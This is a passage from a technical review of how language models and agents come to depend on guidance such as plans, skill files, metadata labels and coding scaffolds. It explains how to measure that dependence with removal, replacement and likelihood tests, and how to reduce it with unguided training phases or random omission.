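The full method scored 2.0 points higher than the model it started from. Training for longer added 0.3 points, training with demonstrations added 0.5, and having a demonstration at test time added 1.2. The control was trained for longer without demonstrations. Without that comparison, training with demonstrations would have appeared to raise the score on unguided tests by 0.8 points instead of 0.5. The starting model had no component for reading demonstrations, so the entire 1.2-point drop when the demonstration is removed is added dependence. The model still did slightly better than the control when tested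 without a demonstration.

The design is worth copying, but the differences are small. Each figure comes from a single evaluation of one training run, and the researchers report no variance. The only hint of how much training runs vary comes from the benchmark's longest tasks, where two runs of the same design scored 65.3% and 65.5%.

### Replacing the guidance instead of deleting it

A drop in performance after guidance is removed shows that something in the guidance mattered, but not what. Deleting a plan shortens the prompt, changes its layout, and removes both the plan's information and its cue to work in steps. Replacing the plan with other text can show which of these changes caused the drop.

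| Replacement for the plan | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| An empty plan section or a generic placeholder | The score recovers | The model needed the familiar layout, not the plan |
| Unrelated text of equal length | The score matches the one with the real plan | The plan's content made no difference |
| Unrelated text of equal length | The score falls below the one with no plan | Extra text does harm by itself |
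| A plan for another task | The score falls far below the one with no plan | The model follows plans even when they don't fit |
| A plan for another task | The score matches the one with no plan | The model ignores the plan or recognises that it is wrong |
| A plan the model writes itself | The score recovers | The model can plan but doesn't do so unless asked |
| A plan the model writes itself | The score stays low | The original plan held knowledge or planning skill that the model lacks |

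The effect of a skill file's length can hide the effect of its content. Yang and Fan compared each skill file with no skill and with an irrelevant skill of almost the same length. Adding the right skill lowered the success rate of all four models they tested. Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 2.3 points with the right skill and 3.5 with the irrelevant one, so the right skill's content raised its success rate by about 1.2 points. GPT-5.1 lost 1.3 points with the right skill and only 0.2 with the irrelevant one, so almost all of its loss came from the content. A developer who only removed the skill would have seen both models improve and might have drawn the same conclusion about both.

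In other cases, neither the length nor the content of the guidance makes a measurable difference. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports pass rates of 67.5% with skills written by a model, 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies and 68.3% with no skill. The first two differed by 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Because the skills' content gave no reliable benefit, this test could not have shown what an agent loses without useful guidance. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills picked by keyword never beat irrelevant ones, and the exact skill a task needed was decisive only if the model lacked that knowledge. A developer should therefore confirm that the guidance helps before testing what happens without it.

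The filler has to be unrelated to the guidance. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a skill file for news writing against general advice on news writing that contained none of the graded rules. The advice still moved one model towards those rules. One of the graded forms appeared in 15 of 43 news briefs with the general advice and in 1 without it. Comparing against such text can show whether the specific rules add anything to general advice, but the text cannot serve as a no-guidance baseline.

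Results from tests with wrong plans need more careful interpretation, because a model can follow a plan that it doesn't need. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) trains models to write a "preplan", an analysis of the problem, before they plan and solve it. It then tests the effect of altering the preplan on a mathematics benchmark, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts at each problem. With a preplan from a different problem, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. Shuffling the preplan's sentences left accuracy at 96.4%, and replacing the preplan with a placeholder with no content caused no such collapse.

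They conclude that the models rely on the preplan's content, but it would be more exact to say that the models follow it. If a placeholder does little harm, the model can manage without the preplan's information, and the 50-point fall measures how badly a false preplan misleads it. A developer can safely drop a plan that the model follows without needing it, but has to make sure that any plan left in the prompt is correct. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a bad, incomplete plan hurt coding agents more than having no plan.

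A correct plan can also appear to work when the model would have done the same thing anyway. *The Default Trap* (2026) tests for this with pairs of reasonable plans that differ only in what to look up first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices. An agent that checks ratings first when given a ratings-first plan may also do so without a plan, so the test includes runs with each plan and with none. An agent that follows plans should change what it looks up first when the plan changes. The test also runs each plan twice with identical input, to separate the plan's effect from random variation between runs.

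The timing of guidance matters in long tasks. On another robot benchmark, Dai and colleagues gave their model a video of a person doing the task. Success on familiar tasks rose by 8 points when the model matched the video to its own progress, but fell 4 points below the score with no video when they shuffled the frames. For a language agent, the developer should also leave the plan out from the start of the run. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) explains that if the plan is removed later, thoughts and actions the agent has already based on it stay in its history and can carry parts of the plan back into its input.

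Testing a model with a plan it wrote itself shows whether it could have supplied the guidance. Before training, Thangarajah and colleagues' coding model gained about a third as much from its own plan as from one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. Sonnet's plan may have helped more because the planning was better or because it included facts about the code that Sonnet had found. Testing again with those facts removed from the plan would help separate these explanations.

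None of these tests is reliable if the plan contains the answer. A model can then score well by copying, and the drop in its score when the plan is removed measures the value of being told the answer, not of having a plan. *GRASP* (2026) counts a plan as leaking if it contains the final answer. In one experiment, a rival planning method's accuracy fell to 27.1% once leaking plans no longer counted, while GRASP's stayed at 55.7%. On scheduling tasks, 103 of the rival's plans contained the answer and none of GRASP's did.

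Searching a plan for the exact answer misses cases where the plan reveals it less directly. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks hints for such leaks, using multiple-choice questions about images. It trains one simple classifier on the answer options alone and another on the options and the hint, without giving either one the question or the image. If the hint improves the guesses, it must contain information about which option is correct. A developer could run the same check on a plan by giving it to a model without the task and asking for the answer.

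### Why a removal drop of zero can mislead

A small removal drop may mean only that the model never used the guidance. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controller with two parts. A planner writes a series of waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper setting and a duration. An executor turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the instruction, so it may be able to determine the movements without the planned positions.

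They measured utility, U, and sensitivity, S. Utility is the removal drop for the planned positions, meaning the fall in success when they replace each target with the robot's current position. Sensitivity is how much the robot's movements change when they alter the plan and hold everything else fixed, as a percentage of the change that the executor's own random noise causes. The table gives the results on a set of long simulated tasks, with 500 attempts per condition.

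| Version of the executor | Success with the full plan | Utility, U | Sensitivity, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 0.0 points | 0.6% |
| Plan fed directly into every layer | 15% | 14 points | 348% |
| Repaired | 96.2% | 7.4 points | 42.6% |

Removing the planned positions did not hurt the original executor's performance because it did not use them, although it did respond to the planned durations. The robot's 91% task completion rate alone would not have shown that the executor did not use the positions.

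The second version's movements depended heavily on the planned positions, yet it failed most tasks, so strong sensitivity to the plan doesn't show that an executor works well either. In the training examples, the distance to the next target is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to predict. The executor could therefore learn to spread that distance over several steps without using the images, and its response to changes in the images was only 27% of the original's. For the repaired version, the researchers limited when the plan could influence the movements, added noise to the planned positions in training and sometimes withheld them. The executor then used the plan while keeping 82% of its response to the images.

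The repaired version has a larger removal drop than the original and also does better with the plan. Without the planned positions, it would score about 88.8%, against 91.0% for the original. That difference could be due to chance on 500 attempts, and the researchers trained each version only once. The repair may therefore do little or no harm if the plan fails, and it adds 5 points when the plan is there. The larger drop is a good sign for a robot that will always have its planner.

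The removal drop can also be small because training has left little guidance to remove. With PATS, the advice library for Shi and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter agent shrank from a peak of 29 entries to 7 by the end of training. The agent then scored 1.7 points higher on ALFWorld without the remaining advice than with it. It did well without advice, but this result doesn't show how it would have responded to losing the larger library it had earlier in training.

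### Likelihood tests

Testing success takes many complete attempts, and with a weak agent most of them fail. A likelihood test instead measures hint reliance per token on a fixed set of reference answers. The model predicts each token of an answer from the task and the tokens before it, and the tester compares its average loss with and without the guidance in the prompt:

gap = unguided loss − guided loss

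A smaller gap after training suggests that the model has absorbed some of what the guidance used to supply.

Shi and colleagues ran such a test before their main experiments, with ten fixed rules instead of the changing library. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, one with the rules in its prompt and one without. Their reference answers were 24 successful rollouts the starting model had produced with the rules. After 50 training steps, the gap had fallen by 38.3%.

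The gap can shrink even if the model gets no better at working without guidance. Suppose the unguided loss stays at 0.70 while the guided loss rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The gap falls by 40%, but only because the model has become worse at using the guidance. A tester should therefore report both losses and compare the unguided loss with that of a control. Shi and colleagues made this comparison and found that, without the rules, the copy trained with them had a loss of 0.601 and the control had a loss of 0.636. The copy trained with the rules therefore gave each reference token about 3.5% more probability on average, which suggests that some of the guided behaviour carried over.

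It is less clear what that behaviour was. The loss covered the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so part of the improvement could be in wording rather than actions. The references also came from a guided model, so an agent that had learned another way to do the tasks would score badly on them. Finally, the model always continues from a correct beginning, whereas in a real attempt an early mistake can ruin the rest.

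The 24 reference rollouts also covered only two games, both about picking up an object and putting it somewhere, and 16 came from one game about putting a credit card on a shelf. Shi and colleagues limit their claim to this small set of tasks. They also tested success on 16 other tasks with five random seeds. Without the rules in the prompt, the copy trained with them succeeded 23.0% of the time and the other copy 17.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With the rules, the first copy succeeded 34.4% of the time, so it still had a removal drop of about 11 points even though its likelihood gap had shrunk by more than a third.

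## Mixing in or ending with unguided examples

The simplest way to reduce dependence on guidance is to leave it out of some of the training data. Even a small share of unguided examples makes training optimize for unguided prompts too. A developer can put these examples at the end of training or mix them in throughout.

Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The guidance is a label before each document, usually the web address it came from. The label helps the model predict the text because an encyclopedia article and a joke about the same person continue very differently. Users' prompts normally have no such label.

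### Ending without labels

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, or "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the documents appear without that line. The loss counts only the document's tokens, because training on the domain name as well slightly lowered the model's scores in early experiments. The last phase uses new documents but keeps the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule.

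The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. They tested them without labels on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt.

| Training | Average score without labels |
|---|---|
| No labels (the unguided control) | 55.7 |
| Labels on every document | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
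| Labels for the first 90%, none for the last 10% (MeCo) | 56.7 |

The model that saw only labelled text scored 5.4 points below the control. CommonsenseQA (37.2 versus 64.8 for the control) and ARC-Challenge (28.8 versus 42.7) account for about three quarters of that loss. The model did better than the control on TruthfulQA. Gao and colleagues did not report its score with labels, so how much it drops without them is unknown.

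In MeCo, leaving the labels out of the last tenth of training raised the average score by 6.4 points, to 1.0 point above the control. The control gained only 0.7 points over its last tenth, so most of MeCo's gain probably came from the model becoming able to use what it already knew when a prompt had no label. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens, 50% more than MeCo, to reach the same score.

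The model could still use labels after the unlabelled phase. When the researchers added invented web addresses suited to each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, MeCo's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the control's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. The choice of label mattered more when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without a label, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

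An unlabelled phase of 20% did about as well as one of 10% (56.8 against 56.7), but 30% lowered the score to 56.2. The researchers ran each experiment once, but repeated the last tenth of the control's training on three different sets of documents. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across these repeats. Complete runs probably vary more, because the repeats shared their first 90%. The 5.4-point loss is much too large to come from variation between runs, but the 0.3-point difference between MeCo and mixing throughout could. MeCo's advantage over the control was smaller at other model sizes: 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion.

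### When labels help a model that will not have them

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages, so they knew exactly what each label revealed. A grammar with five levels of rules generated each sentence. Each level had two possible sets of rules, giving 32 combinations. A full label named the set used at every level. They trained models with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. In the labelled training runs, half of the sentences had a label and half had blank tokens in its place.

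The models trained on labels predicted the next token much better with labels at test time than without. Without labels, their loss matched that of a model that had never seen any. The researchers then tested whether each model could finish a sentence grammatically, given its start but no label.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
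| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Labels that revealed three or more choices ruined performance on the shortest prompts. On longer prompts, labels that revealed one or three choices improved performance by a few points, while full labels made little difference.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same idea, that the best unguided model averages over the guidance it might have had. A model without the label has to infer it from the prompt and then continue the text accordingly. Training with labels makes it easier to learn how each kind of text continues, but gives the model less practice at inferring the label. When the prompt is long, the label is easy to infer and the model benefits from what it learned about continuations, but the lack of practice does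 more harm when a short prompt leaves the label uncertain.

To check this, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the label from the model's activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices revealed. By 50 tokens, they did almost as well as on the model trained without labels.

The account doesn't explain why the models' losses five tokens into a sentence differed by no more than 0.0001, although one model could finish 81% of sentences from there and another could finish none. The reason may be that the loss, as in any likelihood test, measures each prediction after a correct beginning. A developer who checked only the unguided loss would have missed the failure.

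Gao and colleagues' model did much worse without its labels when it had been trained only on labelled documents. Higuchi and colleagues left the labels off half of their sentences, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. When training included unlabelled text, both groups found that labels did not improve prediction on unlabelled text. MeCo's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, against 13.2 for the control. MeCo's gains appeared on benchmarks with five worked examples in the prompt, which give the model plenty of text to infer what kind of document it is reading.

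Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested this explanation on real web text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and left the label off 10% of documents throughout training. The model trained with web addresses as labels averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks with five worked examples in the prompt and 46.9 with none, against 46.7 for ordinary training in both cases. Without examples, a model trained with labels for educational quality scored 0.9 points below ordinary training, but with five it scored about the same. Both patterns fit the idea that labels help only when the prompt is long enough.

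However, Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their MeCo model scored 46.7 with five examples, the same as ordinary training, and 46.2 with none. They suggest that differences in data, models or evaluation software could be responsible. A model's need for some unlabelled text is therefore well supported, but it is less certain that training with labels and then finishing without them beats ordinary training.

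At least one large model has used labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. Each pretraining example began with its type (such as code or book), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these labels, which Gao and colleagues had found slightly harmful. After that, the labels stayed in the input but no longer counted towards the loss, because the team expected the model to have learned to use them by then. The paper's account of the labels mentions no unlabelled phase and no comparison with a model trained without them, so it shows that labels are practical at this scale, but not how much they help or harm the model. If the conversations used in later training had no labels, that training would have served as an unlabelled phase.

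The label can also go after the document. The model then learns to predict the label from the text and cannot come to depend on the label for predicting the text. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed topic labels raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.3 in either position. Web addresses worked better before the document (47.7) than after it (46.8).

### Leaving guidance out at random

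In random omission, also called conditioning dropout, each training example loses its guidance with probability p. The average loss becomes

(1 − p) × guided loss + p × unguided loss

so training improves both cases at once. Developers of image generators use the same technique to let one network draw with or without a caption. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used p = 0.1, and Higuchi and colleagues used p = 0.5.

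Both groups marked the missing label with an empty pair of markers or a row of blank tokens, and put the same marks in the test prompts. A developer who trains a model this way should also put them in the prompts when the model is in use, because a prompt without them would be unlike the training examples.

There is little evidence on the best value of p. If a share u of users' requests will arrive without guidance, setting p = u makes the training loss an average over the same mix of guided and unguided cases that the model will meet in use. This is only a starting point, because guidance can also speed up learning that carries over to unguided requests. Web users supply no labels, so u is 1 for a pretrained model, yet Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got better results with p = 0.1 than with no labels.

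A value of p that works in pretraining may be too low for fine-tuning on a small dataset. With p = 0.1, pretraining on 100 billion tokens includes about 10 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned their coding model on 576 runs, and the same p would remove the plan from only about 58 of those in each pass through the data. After three passes, 0.9³ or 73% of the examples would have appeared only with their plan. With so little data, it makes more sense to include every example both with and without its plan.

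### Random omission in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, omission also changes the attempts the model learns from. In *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025) trained small networks to control simulated machines and hid the machine's state from the network in 10% of cases during updates. This helped on two simple tasks with a few discrete actions, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. On six tasks with continuous movements, it helped little or not at all and sometimes made the final performance worse.

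The experiment is only a rough guide to how a language model behaves when it loses a hint. The model can still read the problem, whereas a network that cannot see the machine has almost nothing to act on.

As an alternative, the researchers never hid the state but combined two predictions at every step. One is π(a | s), the probability of action a given the state s, and the other is π(a), its probability when the network cannot see the state. The network then acts according to

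π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^γ · π(a)^(1 − γ)

where γ sets how strongly to favour actions that the state makes more likely. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary policy. The researchers trained with γ = 1.1 and tried other values at test time.

On Walker2d, a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, ordinary training reached an average reward of 3,056. The new method reached 3,509 when tested with γ = 1.2, but only 2,296 with γ = 1. Each average comes from five training runs, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. If the difference is real, the network did worse than an ordinarily trained one when tested without the adjustment. The method also roughly doubles the compute, because every update needs both predictions.

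This update rule would be a poor remedy for dependence on guidance. With γ = 1.1, the prediction made without the state has a weight of −0.1 in the update, so training makes successful actions less likely when the state is hidden. Qi and colleagues describe this as learning what not to do. If the hidden input were a plan, the same rule would make good answers less likely without the plan. The researchers wanted a way to adjust behaviour at test time, and they did not report how the network performs with the state hidden.

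Researchers can also use random omission to increase dependence. *Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and can use a tool to crop them. Such models often request a crop and then ignore it, because they can still see the original image. During training, *Reframe* therefore removed the original with probability 0.5 after the first successful crop, so that the model had to use the crop. The original always stays at test time.

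They measured dependence by replacing the crops with random or blank ones and calculating what share of the resulting errors a correct crop would fix. This share was 53% after ordinary GRPO and 69% after their method. Access to the tool raised accuracy by 2.0 points after ordinary GRPO and by 3.8 points after their method. The new method also rewarded the model for cropping the right region, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy with blank crops rose too, from 77.0% to 80.1%, which suggests that greater reliance on the tool did not make the model more fragile.

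The same effect could be a problem when a prompt contains several kinds of guidance. A model trained with a plan in only some examples but a skill file in all of them may come to rely more on the skill file. A developer who expects neither to be available at test time should omit both from some training examples.

Random omission also complicates GRPO, which scores each rollout against others for the same problem. Suppose three of four rollouts with the image succeed, but only one of four without it does. In a single group of eight, every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The rollouts without the image have a total advantage of −2, largely because their task was harder. Yuan and colleagues compare rollouts only with others in the same condition, so the one success without the image has an advantage of +1.7 and each failure without it −0.6. However, smaller groups are more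 likely to contain only failures, and such a group provides no training signal.

### Choosing between a final phase and random omission

Neither method adds to the compute needed for pretraining, because unlabelled documents replace labelled ones. With random omission, a developer can test any checkpoint unguided, whereas with a final phase, each checkpoint needs its own unguided training first. Gao and colleagues used 16 billion tokens on this training for every point on their progress curve.

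A final unguided phase lets the developer postpone the decision, and it may be the only option for someone who receives a model already trained with guidance. But it needs fresh data and a learning rate still high enough to change the model. MeCo's final phase ran while the learning rate was still falling, so its results may not hold for a phase added after training is complete. Random omission requires the developer to choose p before training starts and to mark missing guidance consistently.

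Direct comparisons give conflicting results on which approach works better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, ending with a phase of unguided examples scored 0.3 points above mixing them in, while in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments, randomly omitting the guidance scored 1.1 points above a final unguided phase. A developer who needs to test the model throughout training has good reason to prefer random omission. Otherwise, a small trial of both is worthwhile.

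A final unguided phase can be too short to restore unguided performance, or so long that it loses some of the benefit of guidance, as may have happened with MeCo at 30%. A model trained with guidance randomly omitted can recognise unguided prompts but still handle some of them badly. Higuchi and colleagues trained their models with labels missing from half of the sentences, and the models still failed on short prompts, so the unguided test should include the shortest prompts that users are likely to write.

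Mixing in unguided examples and ending with them both work best when the training data contains the right answers, because the model can then learn from every unguided example. Neither helps in reinforcement learning on problems that the model never solves unaided, so some methods withdraw skill files gradually or add hints only when a group's hint-free rollouts fail.

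## Coding agents fine-tuned on plans or inside one scaffold

Developers can leave a plan out of some training examples, but they can't leave out the scaffold, because a coding agent always runs inside one. If all the training runs use the same scaffold, every example includes its prompts, tools and conventions, and the agent may come to depend on them.

Thangarajah and colleagues built DCAS, a program that translates between a scaffold and a model so that the same model can run in several unmodified scaffolds. They compared four scaffolds: OpenHands, the source of most public training runs for coding agents; Claude Code and OpenCode, which have a separate planning phase; and mini-swe-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, accepts only shell commands and has no planning phase.

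### How far scores fall in another scaffold

The researchers tested four fine-tuned models, and the two models they were fine-tuned from, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of issues each model solved.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (starting model)** | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
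| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model)** | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, which was fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, scored 29.3 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. The same switch lowered its starting model's score by 11.2 points, so about 18 points of the drop reflect dependence on the scaffold added by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still beat its starting model in all four scaffolds, by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. Across the models in the table, fine-tuning usually helped less in scaffolds other than the one used in training, but only one of the 16 fine-tuned scores is lower than the starting model's score in the same scaffold (SWE-Lego in OpenCode).

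Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because each starting model's scores span a narrower range than those of any fine-tuned model. But a model with low scores has few points to lose. Qwen3-32B solved 29.0% of the issues in OpenHands, so it could not have lost 29.3 points. In mini-swe-agent it kept only 28% of its OpenHands score, while the three models fine-tuned from it kept between 31% and 71%. SWE-Lego lost fewer points than its starting model (15.0 against 21.0). Of the four fine-tuned models, only Nebius lost a larger share of its score than its starting model when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent.

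The OpenHands scores are also less comparable than the others. All but one come from published reports, while the researchers ran the other tests themselves, so differences in settings may account for part of each drop.

A better comparison is with a model trained in the scaffold where the first model did badly. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes such an experiment with agents that use tools for everyday tasks. The researchers trained one model on runs from a scaffold called ZeroClaw, and another on runs of the same tasks from ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex.

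| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 to 4.6 points in the other two scaffolds. The skill carried over only partly, even though the gains are more alike as proportions of the starting scores (42%, 29% and 38%). As the third row shows, the same starting model reached 32.5% in Codex after training there, almost twice its score after training only in ZeroClaw.

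### Lost skill and incompatible formats

Some of the failures have little to do with how well a model can program. The clearest case is SWE-Lego, which solved 8.4% of the issues in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read most of its tool calls. The same model solved 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold even less like OpenHands, so it had not lost the ability to fix bugs. *SERA* (2026) points out that a model cannot work as a coding agent if it cannot produce valid tool calls.

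Context length caused another such failure. The developers of SERA-32B and Nex-N1 had fine-tuned them for inputs of up to 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with a limit built into Claude Code, so every request failed. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context length and reported the resulting scores. In Claude Code, SERA-32B then solved 33.4% of the issues and Nex-N1 solved 50.8%.

Removing the scaffold altogether can cause similar problems. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM, two models fine-tuned on runs from the SWE-agent scaffold. The models had to write 359 missing methods in Django, a large Python project, each from a description of what the method should do.

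| Model | Without a scaffold | In SWE-agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting model) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Fine-tuning made the 7-billion-parameter model much better inside SWE-agent and nearly useless outside it. Without the scaffold, the model still wrapped its answers in the tags it would have used as an agent, and the test program could not parse them. The tags stopped 113 previously correct answers from running, and another 54 answers gained indentation errors. The model gave 169 fewer correct answers in total, so these two faults could explain nearly all of the loss.

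Without the scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter model kept the required answer format and scored 2.5 points higher than its starting model. Inside SWE-agent, fine-tuning raised its score by 31.0 points, so its added dependence by the formula used so far is large, about 28.5 points. A developer who looked only at added dependence would have wrongly concluded that the model had a problem.

This test did not isolate the effect of removing the scaffold. Without the scaffold, the prompt contained the source file. Inside SWE-agent, the model received only the file's location and had to open the file, write the method and submit it within ten steps. When Shibaev and colleagues allowed the larger model 75 steps, it scored 63.5%, close to its score without a scaffold.

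Format errors do not explain every loss either. The researchers compared seven models fine-tuned to resolve software issues with their starting models on three Django tasks, all without a scaffold. The share of correct answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Among the answers that went from right to wrong, 47.2% had format or parsing errors and 52.8% had mistakes in the code itself. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, scored 7.2 points below its starting model at repairing broken methods. Because these tests changed the task as well as removing the scaffold, forgetting may have caused some of the mistakes.

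### Fine-tuning on runs that contain a plan

Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned models had learned their scaffold's way of planning, and that training a model to plan for itself would help. They first measured how much plans helped Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code before training it. Its own plans added 5.4 points to its score of 42.8%, and plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 15. Plans from a larger open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, raised the score only to 49.2%, and plans from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to between 54.2% and 56.0%, depending on a setting.

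Sonnet's plans led to better results than those of Opus, the stronger model. The researchers suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit and so easier for a small model to follow, or that they may suit Claude Code better. With 500 issues, though, differences of 2 to 4 points could be due to chance.

To create training data, they ran another model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code on issues from a set of about 5,000 that excludes the test issues. GLM-4.7 first explored the code and wrote a plan, then carried it out. They kept the 576 runs that fixed the issue and made two training sets from them. PlanOnly contains only the turns up to the finished plan, and Plan+Exec contains the whole run. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on each set and tested each copy in two ways. In the no-plan test, the model received the issue and started work. In the plan test, it first wrote a plan of at most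 eight steps without changing any code, then received that plan back with an instruction to follow it.

| Training | No plan | Self-written plan | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% | 5.4 |
| PlanOnly | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| Plan+Exec | 52.8% | 55.8% | 3.0 |

Training on plans does not always make a model depend on them. The Plan+Exec model had a plan in its input whenever it practised changing code, yet its score without a plan rose by 10.0 points, well beyond what chance would produce. Its score with a plan rose by 7.6 points, so most of what it learned must have carried over to work without a plan.

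One reason may be that the agent could find out most of what these plans contained for itself. GLM-4.7 wrote them from the issue and the code, and the trained model can read both. The result is therefore weak evidence about plans that contain outside knowledge, such as a customer's unwritten rules, where some loss is unavoidable when the plan is removed.

The researchers also conclude that PlanOnly taught the model the habits of working in Claude Code, such as when to stop exploring, while Plan+Exec also taught it to use a written plan. The evidence for this is thin. Having a plan raised the Plan+Exec model's score by 3.0 points and lowered the PlanOnly model's by 0.6, and this difference of 3.6 points is well within the margin of error of about 6 points for such a comparison. The self-plan condition also allowed up to 500 turns of exploration before the 100 turns for making the repair, so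 even a reliable benefit might come from the extra turns rather than the plan.

The name PlanOnly is also a little misleading. The set has 14,162 training samples, one per turn, or about 25 per run. Most of those turns must have been spent searching and reading code, since writing a plan takes only one. The model may have improved because it learned to find the relevant code with Claude Code's tools, which would help whether or not it planned.

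The experiment also has no unguided control, which would be a model fine-tuned on about the same number of successful Claude Code runs with no planning phase. That model might also have reached 53%. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that their gains combine the effect of planning with the effect of seeing successful runs on similar tasks. They leave three controls to future work: training on execution alone, on the same number of tokens, and on deliberately worse plans. The experiment shows that a model can learn from runs with plans and still work well without a plan, but not that the plans improved the training.

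*PLAN-TUNING* (Parmar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a study in mathematics, does include a control trained without plans. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary worked reasoning and another on solutions that begin with a plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote five plans for each problem, and the researchers kept only highly rated plans that led to the right answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-3-12B scored 65.4% after fine-tuning without plans and 74.2% after fine-tuning with them. Qwen3-8B scored 53.2% and 73.8%, respectively.

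These gains are large, but Parmar and colleagues give no score for either model before training, so ordinary fine-tuning may have made the controls worse. When a fine-tuned copy of Gemma wrote only the plan and the original model carried it out, the score was 83.8%, almost 10 points higher than when one fine-tuned model did both, which hints that fine-tuning did some harm. The plan-trained models were also always allowed to write a plan at test time, so the study supports training a model to plan for itself but does not measure how it performs without a plan.

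### Whether planning explains the gap between scaffolds

If the Plan+Exec model learned a general planning skill in Claude Code, that skill should also help in other scaffolds. To check this, Thangarajah and colleagues tested the model in a newer release of Claude Code, in OpenCode and in mini-swe-agent.

| Scaffold | Before training, no plan | After training, no plan | Before training, own plan | After training, own plan |
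|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training release) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code (newer release) | not tested | 54.6% | not tested | 57.2% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

The paper reports gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but in these comparisons only the trained model writes a plan. When both the trained and untrained models write one, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points. When neither does, they are 1.6 and 3.8 points. Of these last four gains, only the 5.2-point one is clearly larger than the margin of error, which is about 4.4 points for a single comparison.

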